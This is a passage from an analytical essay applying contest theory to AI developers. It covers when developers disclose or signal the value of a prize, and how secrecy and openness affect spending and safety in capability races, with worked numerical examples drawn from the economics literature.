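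Disclosure doesn't always have the intended effect, because the discloser may not know which type of opponent it faces. In the 2021 working paper, Ewerhart and Lareida show that a weak favourite may spend more when it sees proof that the underdog is weak, which they call a "dominant" reaction. A strong underdog may also spend more when it learns that it faces a strong favourite (a "defiant" reaction). The marginal type still discloses, because it gains on average across the opponents it might face.

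The result still holds if the two sides' types are correlated, if one side discloses before the other, or if evidence proves only that a type lies in some range. When only one side has private information, the contest doesn't have to be asymmetric at all. That case best fits the two developers here. Their contest is not uniformly asymmetric, because at w = 3 the informed developer is the underdog if its value is 1 and the favourite if its value is 4.

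Ewerhart and Lareida identify three circumstances in which the principle can fail: the contestants' possible types are too similar, the contestants can commit themselves in advance, or nobody can check the claims. In their model, contestants always ignore claims that nobody can check ("cheap talk"), even when a trustworthy third party passes them on.

An example shows why similarity matters. Suppose each developer's private value is equally likely to be 1 or 4, so neither is the favourite beforehand. If everyone stays silent, a developer with the high value (a high type) earns 1.78. It could earn 1.837 by being the only one to disclose, so universal silence breaks down. If instead every high type is expected to disclose, silence implies a low value. A high type that stays silent then passes for a low type and earns 1.845, compared with 1.78 if it discloses. Proof of a high value discourages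 a low-type rival but provokes a high-type one, and here the loss from provoking a rival outweighs the gain from discouraging one. Neither complete silence nor complete disclosure is therefore an equilibrium. Two leading laboratories with similar prospects may be closer to this example than to the theorem.

### Deciding before or after the tests

Denter and Sisak appear to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that voluntary disclosure often produces less wasteful competition than a legal duty to disclose. The two results differ mainly in when the developer makes its decision.

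In their model, a contestant can choose its disclosure policy before it learns its own value. It then considers its payoffs as both a high type and a low type, and the high type counts for more because it has more to win. The informed developer would commit to secrecy at w = 3 and to disclosure at w = 1. The rival prefers the same policy in each case, because both sides gain from a less intense contest. At w = 3, the rival earns 1.148 if uninformed and 1.119 if informed, so it would turn down the information even if it were free.

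Secrecy lowers spending, and it also gives the prize more often to the developer that values it more. At w = 3, that developer wins 69.6 percent of the time under secrecy and 66.1 percent under disclosure. Compared with disclosure, the uninformed rival spends less against the high type, which values the prize more than the rival does, and more against the low type, which values it less. A legal duty to disclose would therefore raise spending and let the developer that values the prize less win more often.

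A developer that decides after seeing its tests can't keep to that secrecy. If it turns out to be the low type, it will want to publish, and the rival knows this. At w = 3, the outcome is then the same as under a legal duty to disclose, although both sides would have opposed such a duty beforehand. Ewerhart and Grünseis point out that unravelling can leave both contestants worse off in expectation, before either knows its type, even though the type that starts it acts sensibly.

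Denter and Sisak consider a contestant that already knows its value but can only send a costly signal, not prove the value. They find that no information is revealed against a strong rival, because the high type gains more than the low type when the rival holds back, and so would copy any signal the low type sent. It can't copy a genuine proof of a low value. Whether information stays hidden against a strong rival therefore depends on whether the evidence can be checked, as well as on when the developer decides whether to disclose.

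With a common value, the two developers would disagree beforehand about disclosure. The informed developer earns 0.8125 under secrecy and 0.625 under disclosure, while the rival prefers disclosure. A legal duty to disclose would help the rival and hurt the informed developer. If the informed developer can't commit to secrecy, the rival gets the same benefit without a law.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example of the value of commitment, though the hidden fact is a defender's strength, not the value of a prize. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker that doesn't know which it faces expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

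Now an AI adviser that shares the defender's aims learns the defender's type and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. If the adviser stays silent, the attacker infers that the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. An adviser that could commit never to reveal anything would restore the original outcome.

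It is less clear how an AI developer could make such a commitment. The developer could easily break a promise of silence if the news turned out to be useful to disclose. It might do better never to commission the audit that would produce the proof, though it would then lose the audit's other benefits.

### When the highest effort always wins

The incentive to disclose largely disappears in an all-pay auction. At w = 3, the low type earns nothing whether or not the rival knows its value, because a stronger opponent competes away all its profit. The high type earns 1.875 under secrecy and 1 under disclosure. At w = 1, the high type earns 3 in both cases, because an effort of 1 is enough to beat a rival that would never spend more than the prize is worth to it. The low type earns 0.375 under secrecy and nothing if the rival knows its value. The types that start the unravelling in the lottery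 contest therefore gain nothing by disclosing in the auction, so firms can remain silent in equilibrium.

Kovenock and colleagues found a similar reluctance when both firms have private values and decide whether to disclose them before learning them. According to the summary in Szech (2011), *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Two Types*, firms that must reveal everything or nothing never prefer to reveal. If they have to agree on a common policy, sharing leaves their payoffs unchanged.

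The example with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 shows why. Mutual disclosure cuts expected total effort by 1/18, but it also makes efforts more random, so the developer with the lower value wins more often. The prize's expected value to the winner therefore also falls by 1/18, and each developer still earns 1/6 on average. A developer does worse if it alone has to reveal its value. With a value of 1, it would earn about 0.37, compared with 0.5 if both stayed silent.

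Szech shows that this reluctance depends on contestants having to reveal either everything or nothing. In her model, each contestant is either strong, with a low cost of effort, or weak. Each first learns its own probability of being strong, and can share that probability without revealing its actual type. Contestants always want to share it. In the main setting they decide whether to share before they learn the probability, but Szech reports that the result also holds if they decide afterwards, and if they differ in how much they value the prize instead of in cost.

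Suppose a strong contestant's costs are half those of a weak one, the prize is worth 1, and each contestant's probability of being strong is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. Szech's formulas give each an expected profit of 0.125 if they share nothing, 0.156 if they share these probabilities, and 0.125 again if they share their exact types. Sharing the probabilities raises profit because contestants compete less intensely when they know that one is probably strong and the other probably weak, while the remaining doubt about exact types still helps them. For AI developers, the equivalent might be to prove that a system has passed a broad commercial milestone without publishing its expected revenue.

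### An organiser that chooses what to reveal

Sometimes a third party holds the evidence. For example, a government that runs a procurement contest may know what each bidder stands to gain, and it can decide in advance what to announce. Most of the theory assumes that the organiser wants to maximise effort, but a regulator worried about a race might well want to minimise it.

*Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014), a draft of the paper that Zhang and Zhou published in 2016, studies a lottery contest in which one contestant's value is private. The organiser commits to a rule that may reveal everything, nothing or something in between, such as a noisy grade. If the private value can take only two levels, one of the extremes is always optimal. The organiser reveals everything if the rival's value is above the geometric-mean threshold and nothing if it is below.

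The proof depends on how expected total effort changes with q, the probability that the rival assigns to the low value. Any announcement splits the original q into several possible new probabilities that average out to it. When the rival's value is above the threshold, total effort is a convex function of q (it curves upwards), so every such split raises average effort. When the rival's value is below the threshold, the function is concave and every split lowers average effort.

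By the same calculation, a regulator that wanted less spending should make the opposite choice. Unravelling therefore leads to the highest spending that any announcement rule could produce when w = 3, and the lowest when w = 1.

With three or more possible values, revealing everything or nothing is no longer always best. An organiser who wants to maximise effort still reveals everything if the rival is strong enough. If the rival is somewhat weaker, the organiser does best to reveal most values exactly but leave the highest two indistinguishable.

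Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022), in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, extend these results to a continuous range of values. They set the rival's value at 1 and state their thresholds in terms of θ = 1/√v, where v is the informed side's value, so a high θ means a low value. Full disclosure is best when θ is always at least 1, that is, when the informed side never values the prize more than its rival does. This agrees with the rule for two values, because the rival's value is then always above the geometric mean. *Persuasion and Matching* (2023) restates the thresholds with x in place of θ.

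When the informed side always values the prize more than its rival, the best rule groups the possible values in pairs. The highest goes with the lowest, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on towards a single value in the middle, which is the only one revealed exactly. The rival learns the pair but not which of its two values is the true one. Learning that the pair is an extreme one makes the rival spend more if the informed side's value is always at least three times the rival's, and less if it is always between one and three times the rival's. A regulator seems unlikely to know enough about AI developers to run such a scheme.

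In Serena (2021), *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, both contestants have a private type, their cost of effort, which affects performance in the same way as a private value. Each contestant is independently a high type with probability p. Full disclosure produces more total effort than full concealment if p is above one half and less if it is below. Whatever p is, an organiser who wants to maximise effort does best by revealing the types only when both are high.

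With values of 1 or 4 and even odds, Serena's policy produces expected total effort of 1.069, compared with 1.025 under either full disclosure or full concealment. The organiser discloses only when both contestants are high types, who then know they are evenly matched and exert a total effort of 2. Otherwise the organiser stays silent, so a low type knows that its opponent may also be a low type and competes harder than it would against a known high type. An unequal pair exerts a total effort of 0.925, compared with 0.8 if both knew each other's type.

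Reversing the policy wouldn't give a regulator an equally good way to reduce effort. If the organiser revealed the types in every case except when both were high, its silence would show that both were high, which is full disclosure again.

### Reasons to stay silent

Proof is costly in practice, since an audit takes time and staff. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* cites work by Jovanovic and Verrecchia in which such costs let some types stay silent. But the cost has to be large enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which considers managers who disclose information to investors, shows that unravelling can persist unless disclosure would leave some managers with a lower price, net of the cost, than revealing the worst possible news for free.

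In the lottery example at w = 3, a cost above about 0.015 stops the low type from disclosing when the rival expects neither type to disclose. But if the rival expects low types to disclose, it takes a silent low type for a high one, so disclosure is worth 0.042 to the low type. For costs between these two values, no disclosure and full disclosure are both possible, depending on what the rival expects. At w = 1, the high type would disclose at any cost up to 0.193 when neither type is expected to. Auditing costs are therefore more likely to stop a weak developer from disclosing bad news than a strong one from disclosing good news.

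Silence may also mean that the developer has nothing to disclose. Dye's work, which *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* also cites, shows that silence is ambiguous when the other side can't tell whether the silent party is informed. Suppose that at w = 1 there is an even chance that the developer has run no tests, in which case it acts on the average value, 2.5, and can't prove that it is uninformed. A low type can then stay silent and be mistaken for an untested developer, and the rival spends 0.223 against a silent developer instead of the 0.25 it would spend against a known low type.

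At w = 3, the high type does not gain from being taken for an untested developer. The rival would spend 0.744 against an untested developer and 0.735 against a known high type, because the untested developer's value of 2.5 is proportionally closer to the rival's 3 than the high type's value is. The high type therefore prefers to disclose, as the low type does, and only an untested developer stays silent.

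Evidence also becomes outdated. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, the hidden type is how long ago someone observed a changing situation. Certifying recent information can be worth the cost, but the difference between old and slightly older information shrinks with time. Any positive cost therefore prevents full disclosure, and those with stale information stay silent. AI developers may face a similar problem, since a test result from a superseded model is less informative about the next one.

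The rival might also learn from the proof, since an evaluation of how well a system performs could hint at how the developer built it. Suppose disclosure lets the rival get more performance from each dollar. At w = 3, if no other type disclosed, the low type would do better to stay silent too if the leak improved the rival's efficiency by more than 20 percent. The same threshold applies to the high type at w = 1. With a common value, a developer that knows the prize is small would still disclose unless the leak made its rival more than three times as efficient.

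## Theory: signalling a value that cannot be checked

A developer that can't prove what it knows about the prize can still make claims about it or do something costly that its rival can see.

A rival learns nothing from a player merely stating its value in these contests, because every type wants the rival to spend as little as possible and so would make the same claim. In the example where v is 1 or 4 with equal odds, both types would claim a value of 1 to a rival with w = 3 and a value of 4 to a rival with w = 1. If the prize has a common value, both types would claim that it is small.

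Costly signals can produce a separating equilibrium, in which the types act differently, so the rival can infer which type it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, the types act alike and the rival knows only the original odds. For the types to separate, the sender must gain more from being recognised than the signal costs, and the signal must cost the other type more than it would gain by copying it.

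### Giving up part of the prize

Heijnen and Schoonbeek (2017), in *Signaling in a Rent‐Seeking Contest with One‐Sided Asymmetric Information*, study a contestant that promises to give away part of the prize if it wins. In 2007, for example, Barclays committed to invest 20 million euros in the Amsterdam Business School if it won the contest to buy the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO. Celebrities who sue newspapers sometimes promise any damages to charity. Heijnen and Schoonbeek assume the contestant will keep its word, perhaps to protect its reputation.

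If the rival already knew v, the promise would only hurt the developer that made it, because the developer's profit would be v³/(v + w)², which falls whenever v falls. The promise can raise the developer's profit only by changing what the rival believes.

The contestant can promise either a fixed sum or a proportion of the prize. Heijnen and Schoonbeek find that with a fixed sum, a separating equilibrium exists only if the informed player is relatively strong, and the high type makes the promise. With a proportion, a separating equilibrium exists only if the informed player is relatively weak, and the low type makes the promise. In the lottery formulas, the dividing line is again the geometric mean, so a fixed sum can separate the types if w is below √(v_L·v_H), and a proportion can if w is above it.

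The first case is a promise of a fixed sum, with w = 1. The high type wants to be recognised because the rival would then spend less. But if it promises only 0.10, a low type would copy it and earn 0.298, compared with 0.25 if the rival knew the low type's true value. Copying stops being worthwhile once the promise reaches about 0.18. The high type would promise up to 0.35, since a fixed sum matters less to a developer with more to win.

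At 0.18, the high type earns 2.399. It would earn 2.367 if nobody could signal and 2.560 if it could prove its value. The low type makes no promise, which reveals its value, and its profit falls from 0.290 to 0.250. Averaged over the two types, the informed developer earns 1.325, slightly less than the 1.328 it would earn if promises were impossible.

Now let w = 3, so that the low type wants to be recognised. If both types promise 13 percent of the prize, a winning high type gives up four times as much as a winning low type, and that loss is just enough to stop the high type from copying the low type's promise. The low type would promise up to 35 percent if necessary. At 13 percent it earns 0.044, compared with 0.020 if the rival took it for a high type.

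Both types would be better off if nobody could make such promises, since they would then earn 0.047 and 1.482 instead of 0.044 and 1.306. The low type makes the promise anyway because the rival would otherwise assume it faced a high type.

A proportional promise can also separate the types when the prize has a common value, but it leaves the low type much worse off than proving that the prize is small would. If the prize is worth 1 or 4 to both developers, the low type has to give up about 45 percent of it and earns 0.068, compared with 0.25 with proof.

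### A promise to share windfall profits

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause in 2020, under which AI developers would commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to a race model in which developers can sacrifice safety for speed. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, and it is meant to change incentives, not to reveal anything.

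In the model, a developer's payoff is 1 from a safe victory and 0 from a disaster. Suppose it values the winner's profits at 0.6 when they go to good causes. If every developer pledges half its profits, the value of a safe victory falls to 0.8, but the advantage of winning over losing safely halves, because the donations are made whoever wins. Developers therefore have less reason to take risks to win.

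The rival might also learn something from such a pledge. Bova and colleagues compare pledges that developers make before anyone knows their capabilities with pledges they make once everyone knows them. They leave out the case in which each developer knows only its own, because a pledge would then also signal hidden capabilities. The same problem arises when the value of the prize is hidden. Judging by the contest model, the developer with less to gain would be more willing to sign, since the clause takes a proportion of the profits.

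Pledging a share of only very large profits could be a much cheaper signal than pledging a share of the whole prize. Suppose w = 3 and only the informed developer may pledge a share of any winnings above 2. The pledge costs the low type nothing, since its prize is worth only 1. A share of about 21 percent is enough to deter the high type from making the same pledge. The outcome is then the same as if the low type had proved its value, including the rise in expected total effort.

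This depends on rivals trusting the pledge. Bova and colleagues note that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The pledge is also harder to interpret if developers differ in how much they care about the good causes, because one that cares a great deal gives up little by signing, however valuable it thinks the breakthrough is.

### Showing off and lying low

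The informed developer could also spend money on something its rival will notice before the race begins, such as an expensive demonstration. In the model of Denter and colleagues, a newcomer similarly signals its talent to an incumbent whose talent is known. Talent there means a low cost of effort, which works like a high private value. In terms of value, the demonstration costs each type the same, but the high-value type gains more when the rival cuts back.

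With w = 1, a low type would gain 0.11 (0.36 instead of 0.25) if the rival believed it was a high type, and a high type would gain 0.31 (2.56 instead of 2.25) from the same belief. A demonstration that lowers the sender's payoff by 0.11 is therefore enough to deter low types from imitating high types, and a high type still benefits from making it.

With w = 3, no demonstration can reveal the low type, as Denter and Sisak found for strong rivals. This is because the high type has more to gain by copying the demonstration than the low type has by making it (0.256, compared with 0.042). A proportional promise avoids this problem because the high type gives up more by making it than the low type does.

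A developer can thus be stronger than its rival and still prefer to hide it. Denter and colleagues give the example of a mystery swimmer at a high school meet. Revealing that he is Mark Spitz, an Olympic champion well past his prime, makes the others train harder, while revealing that he is Michael Phelps leaves them seeing little point in trying. When w = 3 and the low value is 1, the high type gains by showing off only if the high value exceeds 9.

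When talent can take any value in a range, only newcomers above some threshold signal their talent. The threshold is higher than the incumbent's own talent, so the incumbent can't tell a slightly stronger newcomer from a weak one. Verifiable disclosure would reveal every newcomer's talent in the same contest.

The incumbent also benefits when an exceptional newcomer shows off, because it wastes less effort on a contest it will probably lose. Denter and colleagues find that the incumbent would choose the same threshold as the newcomer. According to their summary of Katsenos (2009), when both contestants' talents are private and drawn from the same distribution, a high type can still separate itself, but only if its opponent is likely enough to be weak.

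### Putting a reputation at stake

*Communication and commitment in contests* (Fu, Gürtler and Münster, 2013) models a "message of confidence", a signal whose sender incurs a penalty k only if it loses the contest. For example, a leader who publicly promises victory, as President Kennedy did in 1961 when he set the goal of landing a man on the moon, faces embarrassment if he fails.

The penalty raises the sender's stake from v to v + k, so the sender tries harder, and a weaker rival may respond by spending less. When everyone knows v, that response is too small to justify the risk of paying the penalty. With v = 4 and w = 1, a penalty of 1 cuts the sender's profit from 2.560 to 2.472. The message can still raise the sender's profit if entering the contest has a fixed cost, because it can keep the rival out. If entry costs 0.03, the rival would enter if there were no message, expecting to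 earn 0.01 net of that cost, but would stay out if the sender had staked 1 on winning.

When v is private, the message can also reveal it. Fu and colleagues assume that the rival and the low type both value the prize at 1, which matches the example with w = 1. If the high value is 4, the message separates the types when the penalty is between 0.337 and 6.66. A smaller penalty wouldn't deter the low type, and a larger one would also deter the high type. If the high value is at least 81/16 (about 5.06), the penalty has no upper limit because the high type loses so rarely.

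The low type may also bluff. If the penalty is only 0.05 and the rival would take silence as proof of a low value, there is a pooling equilibrium in which both types send the message. The low type earns 0.268, more than the 0.25 it would get by staying silent, and the high type earns 2.359. Both would earn a little more if nobody could send messages (0.290 and 2.367). The rival learns nothing, and expected total effort rises slightly, from 0.692 to 0.699. AI developers' confident public forecasts could be an example of such pooling if missing a target causes only slight embarrassment.

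### What signalling costs compared with proof

The table shows the case where w = 1 and the developer's value turns out to be 4. Each signal is the smallest that would deter a low type from copying it. Capability effort includes both developers' spending on the contest itself.

| How the rival learns the value | Informed developer's profit | Total capability effort | Expected cost of the signal |
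|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2.367 | 0.923 | 0 |
| Verifiable proof | 2.560 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Penalty of 0.337 for losing | 2.527 | 0.813 | 0.063 |
| Demonstration costing 0.11 | 2.450 | 0.800 | 0.110 |
| Promise to give up 0.18 after winning | 2.399 | 0.793 | 0.143 |

The penalty for losing is the cheapest signal because a strong developer seldom has to pay it. A promise to give something up after winning costs the most because the strong developer usually wins. The penalty raises capability effort slightly above its level when the value can be proved, because the developer works harder to avoid the penalty. Money given up after winning goes to someone else, so it may not be a loss to society.

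Whether showing off reduces overall spending also depends on the resources it uses. Denter and colleagues conclude that a social norm against showing off raises total effort but makes the more talented contestant less likely to win. Their total doesn't count the resources spent on showing off. In the example with w = 1, such a norm would raise average capability effort from 0.650 to 0.692. But showing off uses another 0.055 on average, which brings overall spending without the norm to 0.705, so the norm would reduce overall spending slightly. With verifiable proof, overall spending would be only 0.650.

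These comparisons apply to contests in which luck plays a part. *Signaling in Contests* (Sela, 2017) finds that costly signals can work in Tullock contests but are ineffective in all-pay contests.

They also assume that money spent on the signal does nothing to help the developer win. Much early spending by AI developers does help, since a data centre built to impress a rival can also train the next model, and staff hired for a demonstration can go on to other research. Denter and colleagues find that their results hold as long as less than two-thirds of the signalling spending counts as effort in the contest. Above that level, a strong contestant may spend early mainly to commit itself to high effort, which discourages even a rival that has nothing left to learn about it.

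Suppose early spending counts in full and the developer can't reverse it. With v = 4 and w = 1, it could spend 1 before the rival moved, and the rival would do best to spend nothing. The developer would earn 3, compared with 2.560 if both moved at the same time and the rival knew v. Total capability spending would be 1 instead of 0.8. Verifiable disclosure wouldn't prevent this extra spending, because the developer gains from moving first even when its value is public. An outsider who saw the new data centre would struggle to tell whether it was meant to inform the rival or deter it.

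## Theory: races in which effort competes with safety

The best-known model of the trade-off between speed and safety is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalise it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In both papers, the developers' capabilities are hidden and the value of the prize is known, so the results on openness don't carry over directly to races in which the prize's value is hidden. But the prize does affect how much safety developers give up.

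### Capability minus safety

In the 2013 model, each developer has a capability c, which stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its performance is

k = c − s.

The developer with the highest performance always wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely, where η measures rivalry. At η = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

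Each developer's capability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. A developer can gain at most one unit of performance by dropping all its precautions, so capability usually decides the race when μ is large, and skipping precautions usually decides it when μ is small.

Suppose there are two developers, and each knows its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a developer with capability c chooses

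s = c / (1 + η), up to a maximum of 1.

To see why, suppose it cuts safety by a small amount ε. It would have won anyway with probability c/μ, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by εc/μ. But the cut also lets it overtake some slightly more capable rivals. Under this rule a rival's performance rises by only η/(1 + η) for each unit of capability, so it overtakes rivals up to ε(1 + η)/η ahead in capability, and the chance of meeting one is ε(1 + η)/(ημ). Each such victory raises its payoff from (1 − η)s to s, a gain of ηs. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = c/(1 + η).

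Now suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the laggard must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level s. It would then get just under s − Δ, compared with (1 − η)s if it let the leader win. The leader can deter it as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which allows the leader a safety level of

s = Δ / η, again up to a maximum of 1.

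When rivalry is 0.9, two developers that both have a capability of 0.9 choose a safety level of 0.47 if capabilities are hidden. If they can see that they are equal, each undercuts the other on safety until neither takes any precautions. Disclosure has the opposite effect on a mismatched pair. A developer with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.63 when it doesn't know its rival's capability, but 1 when it can see that the rival has only 0.3.

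Whether openness raises or lowers the risk on average therefore depends on how often developers turn out to be close. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two developers with η = 0.9.

| Maximum capability μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 60% | 75% | 73% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
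| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 21% |

The race is safest when developers know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A developer that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks with safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. One that doesn't know where it stands has an even chance of winning, so it has more to lose from a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas support this for a developer's knowledge of its own capability, but they also show that knowledge of a rival's capability sometimes lowers the risk. In the first row, public capabilities are slightly safer than private ones, and the difference grows when rivalry is weaker. At η = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if each developer knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both capabilities are public.

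Secrecy about rivals' capabilities becomes safer relative to openness as μ grows. When capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both developers have low capability. When they are public, recklessness requires only that the two capabilities be close, whatever their level. Doubling μ roughly quarters the chance that both capabilities are low but only halves the chance that they are close.

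### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the better performer always wins. If a developer's performance exceeds its rival's by d, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m·d)),

where m is decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20. The 2013 model is the limit as m becomes infinite. Unlike the power r in the lottery formula, m applies to the difference between the two performances and not to their ratio.

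With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, they find that the race is safer with public capabilities when m is below about 6, but safer above that level if each developer knows only its own capability.

Lower decisiveness lets the laggard win more often, which raises the risk because a laggard usually takes fewer precautions. But cutting corners also increases the chance of winning by less, so both developers become more careful. This second effect is much stronger when capabilities are public, because the developers then adjust their safety until their performances are nearly level, and decisiveness matters most when the race is close.

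Suppose two competitors know they are equally matched. If one cuts safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and each extra win is worth ηs to it. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, since it would have won half the time anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(mη). Both competitors therefore take full precautions when m is about 2.2, but their safety level falls to 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20, and approaches zero as m grows without bound.

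The mismatched pair becomes less safe over the same range. At m = 6, a leader with capability 1.2 chooses a safety level of about 0.95, and its rival with capability 0.3 chooses about 0.30. The rival wins 18 percent of the time, so the winner's expected safety is about 0.83, compared with 1 in the limit. This loss of 0.17 is less than half the equals' gain.

When capabilities are hidden, a developer can't adjust its safety to match its rival, so larger gaps in performance remain. In the limit, the average gap is about 0.23, and a developer with a lead of that size still wins 99 percent of the time at m = 20. A small drop in decisiveness therefore gives developers little reason to become more careful.

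For these values, the advantage of secrecy above m = 6 must fade again when decisiveness is very high, because the two risks are almost identical in the limit (second row of the table). With a larger μ the advantage would persist, because the gap between the last two columns widens.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in novel fields and high in the final stages of a race. They infer that knowledge of rivals' capabilities should make early research safer, while secrecy might be better near the end. They take the information setting as given and leave the question of when a state would choose to disclose its capability to future research.

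### The prize in these models

The value of the prize enters both models through rivalry, η. Suppose a developer that loses a safe race is better off by 10 than it would be after a disaster. If winning would add another 10, the prize is half of what the developer has at stake, and η is 0.5. If winning would add 90, η is 0.9. A more valuable prize therefore raises η unless the loser's safe payoff rises with it. Bova and colleagues, who use the same set-up, likewise suggest that rivalry may be low because being first brings little advantage.

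Hostility between the developers can also raise η. Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish hostility from the size of the technological advantage, because even bitter enemies would take few risks for a slightly better fighter jet. They find that greater rivalry never increases safety, whatever the developers know about each other's capabilities. A low fear of disaster has much the same effect as a large prize. If one state minds a disaster less than another, the more cautious state also cuts its precautions in order to compete.

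In these models, both developers have the same rivalry, η, and both know it. The formula for public capabilities still suggests what might happen if η were hidden. The leader chooses its safety level so that the laggard will not try to overtake it, so in this limiting case the η in Δ/η is the laggard's, and how much the leader wants to win makes no difference. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.33 against a laggard with η = 0.9, and 0.67 against one with η = 0.45.

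A laggard with little to gain would then want to prove it, because the leader could take more precautions without losing its place and the laggard would share the benefit of a safer outcome. Every laggard would like the leader to believe it has little to gain, so the leader would not believe an unverified claim and would probably infer from silence that the laggard values the prize highly. This is simpler than the lottery contest, where some types want to look eager and others want to look uninterested. But it assumes that both developers know who is ahead, and nobody appears to have solved the version in which they don't.

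The theory of arms races includes uncertainty about what a rival stands to gain. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work on this by Jervis, Kydd and Fearon, and describe it as a neighbouring literature about the accumulation of existing weapons. Without a model of technology races that combines private information about the prize with a choice of safety, the lottery contest can fill part of the gap.

### A hidden prize and a fixed capacity

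Suppose each developer has one unit of capacity, such as a fixed team of researchers, and whatever it doesn't use for racing goes to safety. Suppose also that a full unit of safety work is worth 1 to the developer whether it wins or loses, perhaps because the work makes its existing products more reliable. The developer then gives up as much by racing as it did in the lottery contest, so its effort is the same, and its safety is 1 minus that effort.

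The table uses the earlier example, in which the informed developer's value is 1 or 4 with equal probability. Total safety is the sum of the two developers' safety. The winner's expected safety is the average of the two, weighted by each developer's chance of winning.

| Case | Informed developer's value | Total safety, hidden → disclosed | Winner's expected safety, hidden → disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
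| Private value, w = 3 | 1 | 1.217 → 1.250 | 0.484 → 0.531 |
| Private value, w = 3 | 4 | 0.435 → 0.286 | 0.180 → 0.125 |
| Private value, w = 3 | average | 0.826 → 0.768 | 0.332 → 0.328 |
| Private value, w = 1 | 1 | 1.538 → 1.500 | 0.768 → 0.750 |
| Private value, w = 1 | 4 | 1.077 → 1.200 | 0.405 → 0.456 |
| Private value, w = 1 | average | 1.308 → 1.350 | 0.586 → 0.603 |
| Common value | 1 | 1.250 → 1.500 | 0.531 → 0.750 |
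| Common value | 4 | 0.500 → 0.000 | 0.203 → 0.000 |
| Common value | average | 0.875 → 0.750 | 0.367 → 0.375 |

Against a rival with a fairly high stake (w = 3), disclosure reduces total safety by 7 percent but the winner's expected safety by only about 1 percent. Against a rival with a low stake, it raises both. With a common value, total safety falls by 14 percent while the winner's expected safety rises slightly.

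The two measures can move in opposite directions because the winner is not a typical developer. A developer that puts more into racing is more likely to win, and it has less left for safety. If the two efforts are x and y, and T is their sum, then

winner's expected safety = 1 − T/2 − (x − y)²/(2T).

The first two terms give the average safety of the two developers. The last term is a penalty for unequal effort, because unequal effort makes the less careful developer more likely to win.

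When the value is common and hidden, the gap between the two developers' efforts makes this penalty 0.070 on average. Disclosure makes the efforts equal, which removes the penalty, but it also lowers the developers' average safety by 0.0625, so the winner is only slightly safer. At w = 3, disclosure reduces the penalty by 0.025 and average safety by 0.029, so the winner's safety barely changes.

These averages combine opposite effects for a small and a large common prize. If the prize is small, disclosure raises the winner's safety from 0.53 to 0.75. If it is large, disclosure lowers the winner's safety from 0.20 to zero, because both developers put their whole capacity into racing. With more capacity, they would have some left for safety, but disclosure would still reduce the winner's safety by the same amount.

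The slight improvement on average also depends on disasters being equally bad in both cases. If a disaster with the more valuable system were just 8 percent worse, disclosure would increase expected harm. A system that is worth more to anyone who builds it is probably more capable, and a more capable system can presumably do more damage. The small rise in the winner's average safety is therefore not reassuring for an AI discovery whose value is mostly common.

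### Whose precautions count

Which measure is more useful depends on where the danger comes from. If only the finished system can cause a disaster, only the winner's safety matters. If a prototype can escape or fail during testing, the loser's precautions matter too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for both by giving the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ, with γ between 0.5 and 1. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because each developer gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. In the simplest case, where nobody knows any capability and the better performer always wins, safety at μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9 falls from 0.80 when only the winner's safety counts to 0.44 when both count equally.

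With the same weights and unchanged efforts, disclosure in the common-value example improves weighted safety only if γ is above about 0.94. In other words, disclosure makes the race more dangerous on average once the loser's conduct accounts for more than roughly 6 percent of overall safety. It makes the race more dangerous at every γ when w = 3 and safer at every γ when w = 1.

### Safety bought after the race

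The results change if the winner buys safety before it deploys, because a winner with more at stake then takes more care.

Suppose the winner can pay 0.2 for tests that remove a 10 percent chance of losing the whole prize, and that the values 1, 3 and 4 already account for the winner's best choice about testing. A winner with a value of 3 or 4 buys the tests, but one with a value of 1 doesn't.

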